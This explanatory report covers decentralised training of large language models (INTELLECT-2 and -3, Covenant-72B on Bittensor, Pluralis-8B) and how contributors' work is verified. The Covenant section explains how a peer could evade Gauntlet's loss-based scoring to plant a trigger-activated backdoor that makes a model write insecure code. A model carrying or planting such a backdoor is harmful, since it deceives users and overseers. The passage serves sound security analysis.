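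Fine-tuning raised INTELLECT-1's MMLU score from 37.5% to 49.9% and its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 8.1% to 38.6%. The fine-tuned version of LLaMA-2-7B scored 47.2% and 24.0% on the same tests. INTELLECT-1 therefore showed no sign of the collapse that Acker and colleagues had found in their small DiLoCo model. However, it had help, because the team trained it partly to imitate the predictions of a much stronger model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

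### Why reinforcement learning suits scattered hardware

For its next model, Prime Intellect turned from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, to reinforcement learning. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, argue that reinforcement learning suits distant machines better because most of the work consists of generating attempts at problems. Only a small part of the hardware has to update the model. One round goes as follows:

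1. A central training cluster sends out the current weights.
2. Many other machines use them to attempt problems, with 16 attempts at each.
3. A program checks the answers and gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
4. The training cluster compares each attempt with the average for the same problem. It then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

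If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Each correct attempt then counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every attempt counts as 0, so the comparison provides no training signal and the cluster needs another problem.

The machines that generate attempts don't need to communicate with each other, and they send back text, which takes up little space. INTELLECT-2 used 4,096 attempts per round. Even at 10,000 tokens each, that is about 41 million tokens, or roughly 160 megabytes at 4 bytes per token. Each machine does have to download the weights, which came to 62 gigabytes for this model. It needs less memory than a training machine because generating text takes little more than the weights themselves. A full training replica of a model with 32 billion parameters takes about 512 gigabytes at 16 bytes per parameter.

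The download is slow, so the machines work with weights that are a few updates old. This matters less than it would in pre-training, because the current model can still learn from a correct solution produced by a slightly older version. Jaghouar and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that its rewards rose just as fast with weights up to four steps old as with no delay. Only the central cluster changes the weights, so there are also no replicas to drift apart. Leela Chess Zero's volunteers had divided the work in much the same way.

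### INTELLECT-2

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had trained to reason step by step. In the spring of 2025, Prime Intellect trained it for two weeks on 285,000 problems in mathematics and programming. Anyone with suitable hardware could generate attempts at the problems, but the company controlled the training cluster, the servers that distributed the weights, and the checking of answers. TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches INTELLECT-2, a 32B reasoning model trained across the globe* (2025), a summary of an interview with the company's Vincent Weisser, puts the cost at roughly $100,000.

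Sending out new weights took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mbps. In the main run, collecting enough checked attempts for a batch took another 29 minutes, so a full batch was ready 43 minutes after the team began sending the weights. Each training step took about 21 minutes, so two steps took about 42. By letting the attempts lag two steps behind, the team kept the training cluster busy almost all the time.

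Open participation let contributors cheat, for instance by running a smaller model. Prime Intellect's defence, TOPLOC, requires each machine to submit short fingerprints of the model's internal values as it generates text. A trusted machine then runs the finished text through the real model and compares the fingerprints. This is up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the model can process all the tokens at once. The fingerprints tolerate small numerical differences between machines running the same model. Such differences had been an obstacle to checking training updates on Psyche.

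A contributor could still get valid fingerprints by writing the text with a small model and then running the large one over it, so the checkers also tested whether the large model would plausibly have chosen those words. A fixed formula assigned the problems so that contributors couldn't pick easy ones. Contributors could also save work by cutting answers short, so an answer had to reach the length limit or stop at a point where the model was reasonably likely to stop. Machines that failed the checks were penalised and removed.

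Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation used about 4.5 times as much computation as training, or 82% of the total. This is surprisingly high, because generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes about 6. If the cluster used every attempt for training, generation would need only a third as much computation as training. A ratio of 4.5 implies at least 13 generated tokens for each one used in training. The team did discard problems on which all attempts got the same reward, but the figure may also reflect the machines' capacity and not just the arithmetic they did.

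In early tests, the larger models tended to collapse after a while during training. One cause was that the standard method does not limit how strongly a single update can push the model away from a bad answer. The team added a limit and kept all updates small, which delayed the collapse but did not rule it out.

The gains were small:

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6% | 78.8% |
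| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 64.8% | 64.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 66.3% | 66.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4% | 81.5% |

Each year's AIME has only 30 questions, so the gain of 2.2 points in 2024 is worth less than one question. The team also wanted users to be able to set how long the model reasons, but the training was too short for it to learn this reliably. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the modest gains to the starting model, since QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. That is plausible, because rewards on the training problems rose significantly. The run is good evidence that strangers' machines can supply usable attempts, but it gives little evidence that the resulting model is as good as one trained on a single cluster.

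### INTELLECT-3 and the return to one cluster

Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that models like INTELLECT-2 might lead to "loose federations of organizations pooling compute". Prime Intellect seemed to be moving in that direction in October 2025, when *This Startup Wants to Spark a US DeepSeek Moment* (2025) reported that INTELLECT-3 would use hardware in different locations. But the company trained the model, which it released in November, on a single cluster of 512 NVIDIA H200 chips.

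INTELLECT-3 has 106 billion parameters, of which it uses 12 billion for any one token. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) describe two months of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on top of GLM-4.5-Air, a base model from the Chinese company Z.ai. INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8% on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam, compared with 84.6% for Z.ai's own finished version of the same base model. It also scored nearly 8 points higher than that version in programming. These gains are much larger than INTELLECT-2's, but they include the effect of extensive fine-tuning on other models' solutions.

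After the move, separate servers still handled generation and training. During reinforcement learning, 44 servers generated attempts and 16 updated the model, so generation took up 73% of the hardware. The software also allowed more delay than before, discarding an attempt only if the weights had changed more than eight times while the model was writing it.

Prime Intellect's announcement, *INTELLECT-3*, gives no reason for training the model on one cluster. Slow links would not obviously have ruled out a scattered run. At 16 bits per number, the weights take up 212 gigabytes and would need about 48 minutes to send at INTELLECT-2's speed. A training step took 25 minutes, so the weights would have arrived about two steps late. The fine-tuning stage is a more likely obstacle, because it used ordinary data parallelism across all 512 chips and needed fast links throughout. With a single cluster,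 a company also does not have to check strangers' results.

Prime Intellect's business has since moved towards helping others train models. Its blog listed no successor to INTELLECT-3 up to June 2026, and its main new product was Lab, a service on which customers adapt existing models with reinforcement learning. MPost's *Prime Intellect Lab Goes Live As General Availability Platform For End-To-End Training* reports more than 10,000 training runs during the test phase. The runs produce adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how an existing model behaves. In July the company raised $130 million from investors including NVIDIA. SVDaily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026) puts its annualised revenue at over $100 million. When the company rewrote its coding agent that autumn, it used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (Thomas, Müller and Karten, *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust*, 2026).

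The company may still use scattered hardware. *Prime Intellect*, an undated customer profile by the cloud provider Nebius, describes a system that generates attempts on every cluster available to the company and then gathers them in one place for training. This is the same design as INTELLECT-2, but with professional data centres instead of volunteers.

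## Covenant-72B and training with unvetted contributors

Anyone with suitable hardware could help train Covenant-72B over the internet. The start-up Covenant AI's model, announced in March 2026, has 72 billion parameters. Contributors computed updates to the model, whereas Prime Intellect had strangers generate attempts at problems for INTELLECT-2 but kept the training on its own machines. Training Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, more than any earlier decentralised run. On standard tests, the model roughly matches LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre in 2023. Automatic checks kept bad contributions from ruining the model, but they can't rule out hidden sabotage. The published communication time doesn't fit the run's published settings.

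### The run

Covenant-72B trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly all of it English web text. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a seventh of what DeepSeek-V3 used.

Each contributor, or peer, held a full replica of the model and needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. At 16 bytes per parameter, a replica takes about 1,160 gigabytes, which fits in the roughly 1,500 gigabytes of memory on eight B200s. The run was permissionless, but joining required owning or renting a top-end server.

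In each round, the peers trained for 30 local steps during a 20-minute window, exchanged updates and all started again from the same weights. A round could include updates from up to 20 peers. Lidin and colleagues report that an average of 24.4 peers submitted updates and 16.9 had theirs included, which means at least 135 chips at a time. At least 70 peers contributed over the whole run. The total may be higher, because the team counted places on the network, and different peers can hold the same place at different times.

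The run took 6,190 rounds, or about 91 days at 21 minutes per round without interruptions. With 16.9 peers per round and the stated batch size, it would have covered 1.2 trillion tokens. The same figure appears in TAO Daily's *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B*, the announcement in a news outlet for the project's blockchain. The difference of about a tenth hardly matters for the comparisons here.

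Contributors supplied the computing power, but a central team at Covenant AI designed the model, chose the data and adjusted the training. Fewer peers took part than the team had planned for, so around local step 80,000 it held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps so the model could still train on the planned amount of text. When the loss stopped improving after about 110,000 steps, the team cut the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65, which helped.

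### SparseLoCo

The peers used SparseLoCo, which combines DiLoCo's local steps with the kind of compression used in DeMo. In each round, peer r starts from the shared weights θ(t) and takes local AdamW steps to reach θᵣ (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025, *Communication Efficient LLM Pre-training with SparseLoCo*).

1. The peer computes its pseudo-gradient: Δᵣ = θ(t) − θᵣ.
2. It adds what it left unsent in earlier rounds: aᵣ = β·eᵣ + Δᵣ, with β = 0.95.
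3. It selects the largest entries and quantises them: sᵣ = Q(Top-k(aᵣ)).
4. It stores the rest for the next round: eᵣ ← aᵣ − sᵣ.
5. It sends sᵣ and downloads the other peers' updates.
6. Every peer averages the R updates and applies the result: θ(t+1) = θ(t) − α·(s₁ + … + s_R)/R.

Steps 2 and 4 are error feedback, and here they also replace DiLoCo's outer momentum. Suppose a weight's pseudo-gradient is 0.1 for ten rounds in a row but never large enough to send. The stored value grows to about 0.8, so when the peer sends it, the update reflects the direction of all ten rounds. If the pseudo-gradient had alternated between 0.1 and −0.1, the stored value would have stayed small. Momentum has much the same effect. In Sarfi and colleagues' tests, adding DiLoCo's momentum to error feedback raised the loss from 2.72 to 3.39, apparently because the two interfere.

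Error feedback loses some information because β shrinks the stored values by 5% per round, so about half of an unsent value is gone after 14 rounds. Lidin and colleagues' claim that error feedback allows heavy compression "without information loss" is therefore slightly too strong.

For the large run, Covenant AI divided the weights into chunks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest entries from each. Every entry needs 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, since 2¹² = 4,096. The compression follows:

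- Uncompressed chunk: 4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits.
- Compressed chunk: 64 × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits.
- Reduction: 131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146 times.

Positions take up six-sevenths of the message. A more compact encoding could reduce them to about 7.4 bits each, but Lidin and colleagues judged that it would add too much overhead at this scale.

Since the peers exchange updates only every 30 steps, each uploads about 4,400 times less than with ordinary data parallelism at 32 bits (146 × 30). As with DeMo, downloads shrink much less. With 20 contributors, each peer downloads 19 updates per round, so the reduction is only about 230 times.

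### The cost in quality

Sarfi and colleagues tested SparseLoCo on small models against DiLoCo and data parallelism. These are the losses for a 512-million-parameter model with 16 replicas:

| Local steps | Data parallelism (AdamW) | DiLoCo | SparseLoCo, 1.56% of entries sent | SparseLoCo, best setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 2.69 | 2.77 | 2.76 | 2.74 (3.12% sent) |
| 100 | 2.69 | 2.94 | 3.06 | 2.88 (12.5% sent) |

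Covenant-72B sent 64 out of 4,096 entries, or 1.56%, which is the setting in the fourth column. With 15 local steps, that setting slightly beat DiLoCo, but its loss was 2.6% higher than with data parallelism. By the scaling law of Charles and colleagues, that gap is roughly equivalent to losing two-fifths of the compute. With 100 local steps, the setting did clearly worse than DiLoCo, because an update that covers more training needs more entries. Covenant-72B used 30 local steps, which is closer to the more favorable 15-step case, and larger models may lose less. Sending twice as many entries would probably have helped, but it would also have doubled the traffic.

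Sending 2-bit values raised the loss only from 2.72 at full precision to 2.73, but sending 1-bit values raised it to 4.98. In Google's Decoupled DiLoCo experiments, the loss had risen by 32% at 2 bits. SparseLoCo probably tolerates coarse rounding better because of error feedback.

### How Gauntlet scores a contribution

Gauntlet, Covenant AI's system for checking strangers' work, measures whether a submitted update improves the model. It doesn't repeat the contributor's calculation, and repeating calculations had been the obstacle for Psyche. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the system with a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

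A program called the validator downloads a peer's update Δ and measures the model's loss L on a random sample of text D before and after a small step in the proposed direction:

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − b·Δ, D)

Here b sets the step size. If the loss falls from 2.400 to 2.396, the score is 0.004. If a faulty update raises the loss to 2.403, the score is −0.003. Scoring an update this way takes far less computing than repeating the peer's training, because the validator only runs the model forward on a little text.

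The scores vary a lot from round to round, and the validator can test only some peers in each round (five in the 1.2-billion-parameter run). It therefore ranks the tested peers and updates a long-term rating for each, much as chess ratings combine the results of many games.

A peer could copy another peer's update and still get a good LossScore. To detect this, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own portion of text. The validator measures the update's LossScore on the assigned text and on other text, then records +1 if the score is better on the assigned text and −1 if it is worse. An honest peer's update might lower the loss by 0.006 on its assigned text and 0.004 on other text, so the peer usually gets +1. A copied update lowers the loss about equally on both, so the copier's results average close to zero. Gauntlet multiplies each peer's rating by the running average of these results, which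 reduces a copier's rating to almost zero.

The validator also runs quicker checks on more of the peers. It checks whether a peer's update arrived on time and in the right format, and compares a few of the peer's weights with its own to see whether the peer is still in sync. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, each failed check cut the running average by a quarter, so four failures in a row cut it by about two-thirds.

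Only the highest-scoring peers contribute to the shared model, up to 20 of them in Covenant-72B. Gauntlet then scales their updates according to the median size, so that an unusually large update doesn't dominate the average. If most updates have a size of about 1 and one has a size of 50, the large one counts about as much as the others after scaling.

### Payment through Bittensor

Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its cryptocurrency, TAO, for contributing to AI projects. Each project has a section of the network, called a subnet. Covenant AI's training platform, Templar, used Subnet 3. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) called Bittensor the largest decentralised AI project by market value, at about $2.12 billion.

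The validator posts scores on the blockchain, which pays the peers accordingly. In the original version of Gauntlet, a peer's share is proportional to the square of the difference between its score and the lowest score. Suppose four peers score 5, 3, 2 and 1. The differences are 4, 2, 1 and 0, and their squares are 16, 4, 1 and 0. The top peer gets 76% of the payment, the next two get 19% and 5%, and the last gets nothing. The steep formula discourages people from splitting their hardware among several weak identities.

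The rewards may have led peers to do more computing than the organisers asked for. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the model at first learned faster than a conventional model trained on the default amount of text, and Lidin and colleagues suggest that peers were processing extra text to raise their scores. The final model matched the conventional one on three benchmarks, but it trained on an estimated 100 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the conventional model. Because the exact amount is unknown, the result doesn't show that the method is as efficient.

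Payment also attracts people who want the money without doing the work. In the 72-billion-parameter run, an average of more than 20 peers submitted updates for the 20 places, yet about three places stayed empty. The checks must have rejected a fair number of submissions. Lidin and colleagues don't break down the rejections by cause, so honest mistakes may have been more common than cheating.

The system is only partly decentralised, although it uses a blockchain. Several validators can score peers, and each must deposit tokens. But in the version Lidin and colleagues described in 2025, the validator with the largest deposit alone chose the contributors and supplied the saved copies of the model. All updates also passed through Cloudflare's storage service. If that validator or Cloudflare's service had stopped, the run would have stopped too, at least until the organisers found a replacement.

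### What the checks can guarantee

Gauntlet is good at catching work that is useless on average. Random numbers, outdated updates and copies earn low scores, and a peer that keeps sending them soon loses its place. The finished model is strong evidence that Gauntlet worked well enough against the mistakes and cheating that occurred.

A good score doesn't prove that a peer followed the instructions. Gauntlet is designed to let peers use more text or better settings, so its scores don't show which text they used. The TOPLOC fingerprints in INTELLECT-2 were used to check something narrower, whether a particular model had produced a given text. A similar check for training would forbid the improvements that Gauntlet is meant to reward.

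This freedom could let a peer plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger. The peer could train honestly on its assigned text but add examples that teach the model to write insecure code whenever a rare phrase appears. The loss on ordinary text would fall as usual, so the LossScore would look normal. The peer would have only about a seventeenth of the influence in each round, but it could continue for thousands of rounds or register several identities. Compression might remove some of the hidden signal, but error feedback would save the removed part for later rounds.

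Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring can miss malicious behaviour, and that a peer can do damage before its rating falls. They published simulations with three peers, including one that processed extra text and one that had fallen behind. Neither was trying to harm the model. Measuring how much sabotage Gauntlet can withstand would require an experiment with deliberate attackers.

Backdoors can also get into models trained outside open networks, because developers train on web pages that anyone can edit. But a peer in an open run can submit changes to the weights directly, and the organisers may not know who that peer is.

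### The 70 seconds of communication

Lidin and colleagues report that each round took 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of communication, over connections that never exceeded 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads. That gives a compute utilisation of 94.5% (1,200 seconds out of 1,270), compared with 83% for INTELLECT-1's global run.

The exchange should take much longer on those connections:

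- Size of one update: 72.7 billion parameters ÷ 64 × 14 bits ≈ 15.9 gigabits, or 2 gigabytes.
- Upload: 15.9 gigabits ÷ 110 Mbps ≈ 145 seconds.
- Download with 20 contributors: 19 × 15.9 gigabits ÷ 500 Mbps ≈ 604 seconds, or about 10 minutes.

Downloading the updates from 17 contributors, close to the average number, would take about 8.5 minutes on a 500 Mbps line. The whole exchange reportedly takes 70 seconds, which is only long enough to download about two updates. The upload alone takes twice as long as that.

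The 70-second figure seems to come from a test on one machine rather than an average over the whole run. In an appendix to the SparseLoCo paper, Sarfi and colleagues give 70 seconds as the average in "test measurements" for a 70-billion-parameter model with 20 peers, with the same two speed limits on the test machine. Because the test used the same set-up, this doesn't explain how 20 updates could arrive so quickly. The more efficient coding of positions described in the same paper would shrink the messages by at most a third, which would still leave nearly 7 minutes of downloading.

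Alternatively, peers may have finished their local steps early and begun transferring data during the 20-minute window. The chips' low average speed suggests that the window had time to spare. A peer processed about 11.8 million tokens per round, which works out to 5.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip over the 20 minutes, or about 24% of a B200's theoretical maximum for this kind of arithmetic. INTELLECT-1's chips reached 43% while computing. If the peers did transfer data during the window, the chips may have been computing for less than the full 20 minutes.

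The numbers would fit much better if the speeds were in megabytes per second, not megabits. At 500 megabytes per second, downloading 19 updates takes 76 seconds, and downloading 16 takes 64. The same mistake would also explain the 12-second exchange time that the SparseLoCo paper gives for a model with 8 billion parameters. With the same compression and 20 peers, that exchange should take more than a minute at 500 megabits per second but about 10 seconds at 500 megabytes per second. This explanation is a guess, and neither paper mentions such an error.

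If the published speeds are correct, communication should have taken 11 to 12.5 minutes per round, and utilisation would have been 62 to 65%. If the speeds were meant to be in megabytes per second, utilisation may well have been near 94.5%, but the peers would have needed connections of about 4 Gbps, which many data centres have but few homes do. Training was feasible in either case. Without compression, uploading a single update in 32-bit precision at 110 Mbps would have taken nearly 6 hours.

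### Comparison with older models

Lidin and colleagues compared the finished model with LLaMA-2-70B (2023) and K2 (2024), two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres. K2 is an open model from the research project LLM360.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
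| Compute (10²² FLOP) | 48 | 55 | 84 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 80.9% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0% | 48.0% | 49.4% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.6% | 82.5% | 82.6% |

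Covenant-72B did slightly better than LLaMA-2-70B on two tests and worse on five, with a little over half the compute. Some of the differences are too small to mean much. For example, Covenant-72B's lead over K2 on MMLU is 1.6 points, but Sarfi and colleagues measured K2's score on that test at 63.9%, which is also 1.6 points below the figure in the table.

The comparison can't show that training over the internet is as efficient as training in a data centre. Most of Covenant-72B's text came from DCLM, a newer collection of carefully filtered web pages. The model's training ended with an annealing stage on 14 billion tokens of better text, including instructions, code and mathematics. This stage used only about 1% of the training text but raised the MMLU score from 62.5% to 67.1%. Without it, Covenant-72B would have scored lower than both older models.

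Covenant-72B's result helps explain why Consilience did so badly. Covenant-72B used only 1.7 times as much compute but scored far higher on MMLU, even before annealing. SparseLoCo also sends only a small fraction of the entries in each update, so discarding most of them doesn't by itself prevent a large model from learning facts. Something specific to DeMo could still have hurt Consilience, but Consilience's data and training recipe now seem more likely causes.

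Fine-tuning Covenant-72B also did not produce the collapse that Acker and colleagues had seen in their small DiLoCo model. The team fine-tuned it separately from the network on another 14.8 billion tokens. The resulting chat model scored 67.4% on MMLU, compared with 67.9% for K2's chat version and 63.1% for LLaMA-2's. It followed instructions much better than both, scoring 64.7% on IFEval, but did worse than both on two tests of multi-step reasoning. On grade-school mathematics it scored 63.9%, between LLaMA-2's 52.2% and K2's 79.0%.

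### Against the open models of 2026

Clark wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024, but that it "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026". That seems fair, even generous, because Covenant-72B's chat version solved 26.3% of the problems in MATH, a collection of school competition problems. INTELLECT-3 had already solved 90.8% of the 2024 AIME, which is generally harder than MATH.

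Compute is only part of the reason. Covenant AI left examples of step-by-step reasoning out of the fine-tuning data and did not use the large-scale reinforcement learning behind INTELLECT-3's results. The model trained on passages of at most 2,048 tokens, and fine-tuning extended this limit to 8,192, which is still too short for many of the programming and research tasks people now give AI systems. These gaps are weak evidence about low-communication training, because a team could add longer texts and reinforcement learning afterwards on a single cluster, though the base model's limited compute would be harder to make up for.

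### The break with Bittensor

Covenant AI left Bittensor within about six weeks of announcing the model. According to the German report *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, published by BTC-ECHO, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, called the network's decentralisation "theatre". He accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling far more than the network's public image suggested. Covenant AI said that its subnets had lost their token payments, that it had lost moderation rights, and that visible token sales had put it under economic pressure. BTC-ECHO noted that nobody had independently confirmed these claims. Dare and Steeves had both co-written the Gauntlet paper a year earlier.

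TAO fell by about 18% after the announcement. When contributors are paid in a cryptocurrency, their reward can suddenly lose value while their electricity and server rental cost the same. If Covenant AI's account is true, someone with enough influence over Bittensor could also stop payments to a project, which might end a training run without access to its computers. Steeves's side announced plans to tie ownership of a subnet more closely to locked-up tokens, which BTC-ECHO read as a possible sign that the old rules had been inadequate.

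The weights of Covenant-72B remain available under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Subnet 3 also continued without its founders. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans for a model nearly 14 times as large as Covenant-72B. BlockEden.xyz sells blockchain services, and its article does not show that the run was working.

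Covenant-72B's method would need major changes to train a model with a trillion parameters. A full replica would need about 16 terabytes of memory, or roughly 11 servers with eight B200s each, connected by fast links. With the same compression, one update would be 27 gigabytes, and downloading 19 of them at 500 Mbps would take more than two hours. Contributors would need small data centres, or the organisers would have to divide the model among them.

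## Pluralis-8B and splitting a model across consumer GPUs

In the pre-training runs described so far, every contributor had to hold a full copy of the model, which shuts out small machines. Covenant-72B required a server with eight B200s. Even a model with 8.6 billion parameters takes about 138 gigabytes of memory to train at 16 bytes per parameter, and an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming GPU, has 24. The company Pluralis Research avoids this problem by giving each machine only a few of the model's layers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained a model of that size, Pluralis-8B, over the internet in May and June 2026. The run shows that small GPUs can together train a model too large for any one of them to train alone. But Pluralis's own machines probably did more than half of the computing, and the evidence conflicts on how much the method lowers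 the model's quality.

### Sending activations

In pipeline parallelism, the organisers divide the model's layers into consecutive groups, called stages, and put each stage on a different machine. A piece of text passes through them as follows:

1. The first machine turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), runs its layers on the vectors and sends the results, called activations, to the next machine.
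2. Each machine runs its own layers and passes the activations on. The last one predicts the text and measures the error.
3. The last machine sends back a vector for each token that describes how the error would change if the activations changed. Each machine uses these vectors to compute the gradient for its own layers, then sends similar vectors to the machine before it.

While one piece of text is at the third stage, others are at the first and second, so every machine has work to do.

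The machines can't reduce traffic by synchronising less often, as DiLoCo's replicas do, because every token has to pass through every stage. Pluralis-8B uses a vector of 5,120 numbers for each token and passages of 4,096 tokens. At 32 bits per number, the activations for one passage come to 671 megabits, which take 3.4 seconds to send at 200 Mbps. A contributor's GPU typically needed only 0.28 seconds to process them.

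### The square-cube law

Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *SWARM Parallelism*, pointed out that this problem shrinks as models grow. If the vectors have d numbers, a machine sends d numbers per token, but each layer has about 12d² weights to multiply them by. Doubling the width d doubles what the machine sends and quadruples what it computes. The table works this out for a stage of four layers on a chip that performs 50 trillion operations per second:

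| Forward pass, per token | Width 5,120 | Width 10,240 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights in the stage | 1.26 billion | 5.03 billion |
| Computing | 2.5 billion FLOP | 10.1 billion FLOP |
| Computing time | 50 microseconds | 201 microseconds |
| Data to send | 164 kilobits | 328 kilobits |
| Bandwidth needed to keep up | 3.3 Gbps | 1.6 Gbps |

The name "square-cube law" comes from the case where the number of tokens doubles along with the width. The data then grows fourfold (two squared) and the computing eightfold (two cubed), so the required bandwidth again halves. Ryabinin and colleagues found that some larger models could already train at full efficiency with hundreds of megabits per second. Tensor parallelism, which splits individual layers, would be practical at 500 Mbps only for layers more than 65,536 units wide, about 13 times the width of Pluralis-8B.

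Avraham and colleagues expect splitting to get easier as models grow, but their calculation assumes that each machine holds at least as many layers as before. That requires contributors to have spare memory or buy bigger GPUs. A layer twice as wide has four times as many weights, so a GPU with room for four of the old layers can hold only one of the new ones. It then does the same amount of computing per token as before but sends twice as much data.

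### Confining activations to a subspace

At the size of Pluralis-8B, the square-cube effect alone is not enough, so the machines also have to compress the activations. This is harder than compressing gradients because the next stage computes with the compressed activations, and errors can grow from layer to layer. Error feedback doesn't help, because the missing part would arrive after the next stage had already processed the text.

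*Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) solved this by changing the model so that its activations can be represented with fewer numbers. Each layer of a language model adds a vector to a token's vector. The method restricts these added vectors to a small, shared subspace, so each is a combination of the same few fixed directions.

Suppose each vector has two numbers, and the layers can add only multiples of (0.6, 0.8). A token starts as (1, 2), and the layers add 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which gives (4, 6). The sender subtracts the starting vector and transmits only the number 5. The receiver looks up the token's starting vector in its own table, adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) and gets exactly (4, 6).

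Pluralis-8B uses about 51 directions for vectors of 5,120 numbers, so it sends a hundredth as much data. The activations for one passage shrink to 6.7 megabits, which take 0.03 seconds to send at 200 Mbps. The machines compress the backward pass in the same way. In the original method, the program had to push the weights back into the subspace after training steps. Pluralis-8B has this restriction built into its weight matrices, which reduces its trainable parameters from about 12 billion to 8.6 billion.

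### The cost in quality

The receiver recovers the activations exactly, but the model's layers can change each vector in only 51 directions. Ramasinghe and colleagues argue that this limit does little harm, because the affected matrices drift towards a few dominant directions during ordinary training. They report no loss of quality. In their longest test relative to model size, a compressed model with 640 million parameters reached a perplexity of 12.53 on C4, against 12.61 for an uncompressed one.

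Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, got a very different result. They compared Subspace Networks with their own method, MAPL, which lets each boundary between stages learn its own directions. These are the losses with four stages:

| Parameters | Compression | Uncompressed | Subspace Networks | MAPL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
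| 150 million | 4× | 3.13 | 3.39 (+8%) | 3.16 (+1%) |
| 500 million | 6× | 2.84 | 3.09 (+9%) | 2.79 (−2%) |
| 1 billion | 8× | 2.68 | 3.05 (+14%) | 2.72 (+1%) |

Under the scaling law of Charles and colleagues, a 14% higher loss is roughly equivalent to training with one-fifteenth of the compute. The largest model's average score on four benchmarks fell from 44.1% to 37.6%. These results are for the Muon optimiser, but with AdamW, which Pluralis-8B used, the loss was 26% higher.

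Janson and colleagues have a rival method to promote, and they used the same settings for every method instead of tuning each one. But they found a large penalty with far milder compression than Pluralis uses. They also examined an ordinary model with 150 million parameters and found that capturing 99% of the variation in its activations took about a quarter of the possible directions, while Pluralis-8B allows 1%. A model can adapt to such a restriction during training, but the restriction still seems likely to hurt performance at least slightly.

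The large run doesn't settle the disagreement, because Avraham and colleagues compared its loss with that of a dedicated-cluster run that used the same compression. The cluster run's loss was slightly lower over the 27,000 steps it lasted, which shows that unreliable machines and slow connections did little extra harm. Measuring how much compression affects the loss would require an ordinary model trained on the same text.

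Avraham and colleagues don't report benchmark scores either, although the project's public dashboard tracked accuracy on standard tests. They wanted to test the system, not to produce a leading model. Readers can infer little about the model's abilities from its final training loss of 2.41 without a conventionally trained model to compare it with.

### Who did the computing

Pluralis-8B trained on 500 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu over 40 days. The rule of thumb gives its training compute:

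6 × 8.6 billion parameters × 500 billion tokens ≈ 2.6 × 10²² FLOP

Avraham and colleagues measured 3.08 × 10²² FLOP. The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with each other, which probably explains most of the difference. By either figure, the run used at most about half as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and around a twentieth as much as Covenant-72B.

In total, 176 operators contributed 330 machines, but Pluralis admitted only about 60 at a time. These machines could join only the five middle stages. Pluralis ran the first and last stages alone and kept four of its own machines in each middle stage. The table shows the division of work during a stable part of the run. The last column combines the machines' theoretical speed with the share of it they achieved.

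| Stages | Layers | Machines | Share of maximum speed | Share of the arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 6 | 8 (all Pluralis) | 39% | 16% |
| Five middle stages | 20 | about 80 (20 Pluralis) | 19–22% | 56% |
| Last | 6 | 16 (all Pluralis) | 36% | 29% |

Pluralis therefore did about 44% of all the arithmetic just by running two stages alone. If its machines in the middle stages did no more than their proportional share, its total was about 58%. It also did all the work for the first 5,000 of the 60,000 steps.

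Gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and 5090, were in 55% of the contributors' machines, and the rest had workstation cards or the L40S, a data-centre card. By late June, only about 40% of the machines online had one of the two gaming cards. The median contributor had 504 gigabytes of RAM, many times what a home computer has, so many of these machines were probably servers.

### Speed and efficiency

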